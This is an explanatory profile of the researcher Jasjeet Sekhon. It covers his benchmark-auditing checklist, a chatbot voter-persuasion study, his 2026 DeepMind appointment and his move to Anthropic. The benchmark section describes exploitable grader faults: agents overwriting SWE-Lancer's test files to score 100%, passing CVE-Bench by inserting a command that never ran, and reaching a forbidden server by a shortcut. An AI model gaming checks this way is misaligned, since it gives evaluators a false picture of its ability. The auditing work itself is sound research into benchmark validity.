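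Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound benchmark. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the skill being tested, and the grader should record a success if and only if the agent has completed the task. They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven failed the first condition, seven failed the second, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

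| Benchmark | Task | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline part) | Customer service | Counts doing nothing as success on impossible requests | An idle agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Programming | Lets agents overwrite the files that test their work | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | Varies the numbers in its test data but not their arrangement | About 31 points too high |
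| WebArena | Using websites | Accepts answers padded with irrelevant text, and some empty ones | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser part) | Using a computer | Relies on live websites that have since changed | 28 points too low for one agent |

τ-bench sensibly included requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and defined success on them as leaving the booking database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged, so this fault let it score 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. Testing an idle agent, which should score zero, is much like the placebo tests that Sekhon had recommended to political scientists.

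The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can break into websites. In one kind of attack, the attacker cannot see a site's database but can test guesses about its contents by instructing it to pause if a guess is correct, then timing the reply. CVE-Bench checked for this attack by searching the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere, even where it never ran. This fault inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Another fault let agents use a shortcut to reach a supposedly forbidden server, and closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

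### The cost of persuading a voter

Sekhon returned to elections, the subject of his butterfly-ballot work, in a paper on whether chatbots could sway voters on a large scale. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) lists him fifth of six authors, in alphabetical order. His co-author Joshua Kalla had co-run the Miami doorstep experiment that Sekhon reanalysed with the X-learner.

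Most earlier studies had measured how persuasive an LLM's messages are once people read them. Chen and colleagues argued that this left out part of the problem, because a campaign must first pay to get people's attention.

They began with the half that others had studied. In their first experiment, 5,198 people saw one of the following:

- a video unrelated to immigration, as a placebo
- a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents
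- a chatbot, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that made the same case and either admitted to being an AI or claimed to be human

The chatbot moved people by 0.36 points on a five-point scale of support for such policies, and the video moved them by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20 among the 3,412 people who answered again. Whether the chatbot claimed to be human made no detectable difference.

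A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered immigration, transgender people's use of toilets and the minimum wage, with the chatbot taking the conservative side on the last. The adverts and the chatbot increased the share of supporters by about the same amount, but the adverts did 0.06 points better on the five-point scale.

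Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one person using the lasting effect from the first experiment, an increase of about five percentage points in support. They spent about $200 on Facebook-style adverts inviting people to chat with the bot, which led to 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including the cost of running the model. If one conversation in 20 changes a person's mind, persuading one person costs 20 times $3.68, or about $74. Offering people $1 to take part reduced the cost to $53, and recruiting them through a paid survey site reduced it to $48.

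The cost estimate for video adverts assumed a price of $50 per thousand views, or five cents each. It also assumed that an advert would have only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, because people in an experiment have to pay attention. On those assumptions, persuading one person would take 2,000 views and cost $100.

The chatbot's apparent advantage depends heavily on that last assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive outside the experiment. The lowest answer was 1% and the median was 14%, which would reduce the cost of the adverts to about $7 per person. They made no such reduction for the chatbot, although they noticed that people recruited through the social media adverts engaged less than the survey participants. If real conversations were half as effective, the chatbot would cost between $96 and $148 per person. They acknowledged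 both assumptions as limitations. A "persuaded voter" here means someone who changed their view on one policy, not necessarily their vote.

The other obstacle was finding enough people willing to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, 73 said at least two things to it. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat than ordinary campaigning, but warned that this could change quickly as models improve and more people use them. Both models they tested are now well out of date.

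## The Google DeepMind appointment of March 2026 and what followed

By early 2026, Sekhon had spent three years studying language models and building investment tools that used them. On 18 March, Hassabis announced on LinkedIn that Sekhon was joining Google DeepMind as chief strategy officer.

### The announcement

Chowdhry, in *Google DeepMind*, quotes Hassabis's post. Hassabis wrote that DeepMind was founded in 2010 on the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be the most transformative technology ever invented. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. He wrote that AGI could speed up science and medicine and make people more productive, but that it also brought enormous challenges and needed careful stewardship. He presented hiring Sekhon as part of DeepMind's contribution to that stewardship, and wrote that Sekhon would "partner with me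 on strategy cutting across research, commercialisation, policy and more".

The three areas often compete for the same resources. Chips being used to train a new model can't serve customers at the same time, and a lab that delays a release to run more safety tests may lose sales to a competitor. A strategy chief weighs such choices across departments that would each decide them differently. It is unclear how much of this Sekhon could decide himself. A June 2026 entry on Bridgewater's website credits him with leading "cross-cutting initiatives" in the same three areas, but it doesn't mention a team, a budget or any decision that was his alone.

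Sekhon posted his own statement the next day, according to CRN. He called AGI a technology "without precedent" and said he was committed to guiding it responsibly for everyone's benefit. He said he was joining DeepMind because he believed it was "the frontier lab best positioned to develop AGI safely to empower humans". (A frontier lab is one that builds the most capable models.) In the passages that CRN and Business Today quote, he doesn't give reasons for that judgement or compare DeepMind with other labs.

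He also said that AIA Labs "manages billions of dollars and generates alpha in global markets". Alpha is return that comes from skill rather than from bearing ordinary market risk. The fund's reported size supports the claim about billions, but its record was too short to show whether it generated alpha.

### "Uniquely experienced"

In the text that Chowdhry quotes, Hassabis called Sekhon "uniquely experienced" for the role and gave one reason, his "having served as Chief Scientist and Head of AI at Bridgewater Associates". Hassabis ended the sentence by saying that Sekhon was joining Bridgewater's board, but that was a new position rather than past experience. He did not mention Sekhon's professorships at Harvard, Berkeley and Yale, his statistical methods or his papers on language models.

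Nobody outside DeepMind can test the word "uniquely", because that would require knowing who else could have done the job, and announcements of senior hires tend to be generous with praise. The reason Hassabis gave is more informative. Sekhon's post as chief scientist is clearly relevant to research, and it is relevant to commercialisation because the lab's work became a product that clients paid for, but it has no obvious connection with policy.

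In its biography of Sekhon, Bridgewater describes his speciality as estimating causal relationships from limited data with a weak signal, and says that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Netflix have built his methods into their machine-learning platforms. If so, Google was using his work before it hired him. Bridgewater doesn't identify the methods or say how much the companies rely on them, and employers write such biographies partly to impress clients.

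That speciality could matter to a strategist, although Hassabis did not argue this. Suppose an AI company offers a discount to the 100 business customers it thinks are most likely to leave. Thirty of them leave anyway, but perhaps 50 would have left without the discount. Of another 100 customers who got no discount, ten leave. A manager who compared the two groups could be misled by confounding, conclude that the discount tripled the losses, and cancel an offer that was working. Larger strategic choices are harder to evaluate, because a company makes each one only once and has no comparison group.

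### What DeepMind needed in early 2026

Google was in a fairly strong position when it hired Sekhon. Sen reported that it had narrowed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic after a slow start, and that its advances in AI had helped its share price nearly double in a year. According to Business Today, those two competitors still dominated the market for business AI tools. DeepMind's recent releases included the Gemini 3 models, and Google had released Gemini Enterprise, a product for businesses.

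The range of DeepMind's work made priorities hard to set. CRN's list of DeepMind's releases from the previous year includes Nano Banana, which edits photographs; AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA; and SpeciesNet, which identifies animals in pictures from automatic cameras. Nano Banana can attract millions of consumers, while AlphaGenome and SpeciesNet may matter more to science but have no comparable market.

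Google's spending plans made the commercial side of the job more pressing. In the last quarter of 2025, according to CRN, Google's total revenue was $114 billion, up 18% on a year earlier. Its cloud business, which sells computing power and AI services to other companies, brought in $17.7 billion, up 48%. For 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion. At the fourth-quarter rate, that is about two and a half times the cloud business's annual revenue and roughly 40% of Google's total. The new equipment also supports search, advertising and Google's other products, so the comparison with cloud revenue overstates the risk. Even so, spending on this scale gave the company a strong reason to plan research and sales together.

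In April, soon after Sekhon arrived, Google made a deal with the Pentagon that allows the military to use its technology. Several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Sekhon may not have had any part in the deal, but his remit covered decisions of this kind because it affected Google's revenue, its relations with government and its ability to keep researchers.

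### Sekhon's policy record

Much of Sekhon's research deals with questions that governments and courts must decide. He offered evidence in the lawsuit over Palm Beach County's ballot, argued against relying on routine hospital data to judge new cancer drugs, and helped estimate the cost of persuading voters with a chatbot. His co-authors on the checklist for AI benchmarks included staff from the British government's AI safety institute.

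This is experience of producing evidence for policy, not of making or negotiating policy. A lab's policy staff may have to explain a model's risks to a parliamentary committee, argue over the wording of a bill or agree the terms on which an army can use the lab's software. A researcher can be right about the facts and still not influence such decisions. Sekhon had seen this early in his career, when the Florida courts settled the ballot case on legal grounds without hearing the statistical evidence.

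Bridgewater's biography of Sekhon and Hassabis's post, as Chowdhry quotes it, mention no government position, advisory role or testimony. The reports by Sen, CRN and Business Today describe only academic and business careers. Sekhon may still have had such experience, because all of these texts are short and professors often advise public bodies without the work appearing in a company biography. Hassabis gave him a job that included policy without citing any policy experience as a reason.

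### A seat on an investor's board

Sekhon joined Bridgewater's board of directors when he left its staff. Business Today wrote that he would "remain" on the board, but Hassabis, Sekhon and Sen all described the seat as new. Directors oversee a company's management and do not normally choose its investments.

Holding both positions still created a potential conflict of interest. AI spending had become large enough to matter to Bridgewater's macro funds, and Alphabet's planned spending alone equaled more than a quarter of the $650 billion that Bridgewater expected large technology companies to invest in 2026. DeepMind's strategy chief might well learn before the public did that Alphabet was about to raise or cut its spending. An investor who traded on that information could profit at other people's expense, and the trades could be illegal.

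Companies usually manage such potential conflicts by having the director leave the room when the board discusses a subject involving his other employer, and both companies can restrict what he sees and shares. Neither Hassabis's post nor Bridgewater's June entry describes any such arrangement, though companies seldom publish them. Sen's report on the appointment mentions the board seat but not a potential conflict. Hassabis did disclose the seat publicly on the day he announced the hire.

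A second, less obvious overlap involved DeepMind's two main competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bridgewater had ties to them through its AI fund's plans and Jensen's personal investments, and Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategist, now helped to oversee Bridgewater. That role could have given him a useful view of what a demanding customer wanted from AI models. It also meant he had duties to two organisations whose interests might differ, for instance if Bridgewater was choosing between Google's models and a competitor's.

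### Hassabis gives up the chief executive post

Less than five months after Sekhon's appointment, Demis Hassabis, whom he had come to work with, stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and took a different job. On 5 August 2026 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told DeepMind's staff about the new leadership structure in a message that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). The table combines details from *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) and *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026).

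| Person | Before 5 August | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of DeepMind; head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company | Chairman of DeepMind; chief scientist of Alphabet; still head of Isomorphic Labs |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of DeepMind; Alphabet's chief AI architect | Senior vice president in charge of DeepMind's daily operations and the Gemini models |
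| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist | Co-founder of Discovery Loop, a new company that aims to automate research |

Google did not appoint another chief executive for DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Pichai and works in California, while Hassabis is based in London. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis told staff he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". A Google spokesperson said his expanded role would concentrate on science and long-term strategy. Hassabis also wrote that he believed AGI was close and the next steps would be critical for humanity.

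After the change, Hassabis kept long-term strategy, but Kavukcuoglu controlled the development of DeepMind's main commercial product. Sekhon's job had been meant to connect the two. Nolan's report does not mention Sekhon, so it is unclear whether he kept working mainly with Hassabis or began reporting to Kavukcuoglu. He seems to have kept his title, because reports in November still called him chief strategy officer.

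At the time of the reorganisation, Google was well behind schedule on Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, which it had planned to release in June. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead the Gemini project, had left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left for Anthropic. Three other senior researchers went with Dean to Discovery Loop, though Alphabet is a founding investor in that company and will supply its computing power. Pichai insisted that Google still had the talent, computing power and access to customers that it needed. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the news, which suggests how valuable advance knowledge of DeepMind's affairs could be to an investor.

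These troubles are poor evidence about Sekhon's work. He arrived only about three months before the planned release of Gemini 3.5 Pro, and researchers had many possible reasons to leave. Nobody can observe how DeepMind would have fared without him, and no good comparison group exists, since OpenAI and Anthropic differed from DeepMind in far more than their choice of strategy chief.

### The move to Anthropic

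On Monday 16 November, Sekhon announced on X that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. *谷歌DeepMind战略主管Jasjeet Sekhon跳槽加入Anthropic* (2026), by 财联社 (Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency), reported that an Anthropic spokesperson had confirmed the hire and that Sekhon was about to join. But 界面新闻 and *谷歌DeepMind首席战略官Jasjeet Sekhon加入Anthropic* (2026), by 第一财经 (Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet), reported that he had already joined. None of the three reports gives his new title.

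All three outlets reported, in Chinese, that he wants to get Claude to practise and keep to 认知严谨性, which roughly means epistemic rigour. They reported no reason for his departure. Eight months earlier he had called DeepMind the lab best placed to develop AGI safely. In the reported parts of his post, he does not say that he had changed his mind or that the August reorganisation had weakened his position. He may have preferred the new work, which need not imply any criticism of DeepMind.

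It is also unclear whether Sekhon is still on Bridgewater's board. Bridgewater listed him as a director in June, and the three reports of his move do not mention the seat. If he has kept it, he has the same potential conflict at Anthropic, which also has spending plans and unreleased models that would interest an investor. Jensen's personal stake would make the connection closer than it was at DeepMind.

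Epistemic rigour generally means believing things only as firmly as the evidence allows, which for a language model includes being well calibrated. An overconfident model would lead users to rely on it too much, whereas the AIA Forecaster team had found its models too cautious.

Another part is recognising when data cannot support a conclusion. Given only the hospital's recorded scores, a rigorous model would request information about how the doctor chose whom to treat before estimating the drug's effect. This is hard to train because a confident answer often sounds more helpful than a request for information, so people who rate answers may prefer it. The three briefs do not specify which of these problems Sekhon will work on, but both are much closer to his published research than the commercial and policy parts of his DeepMind job were.
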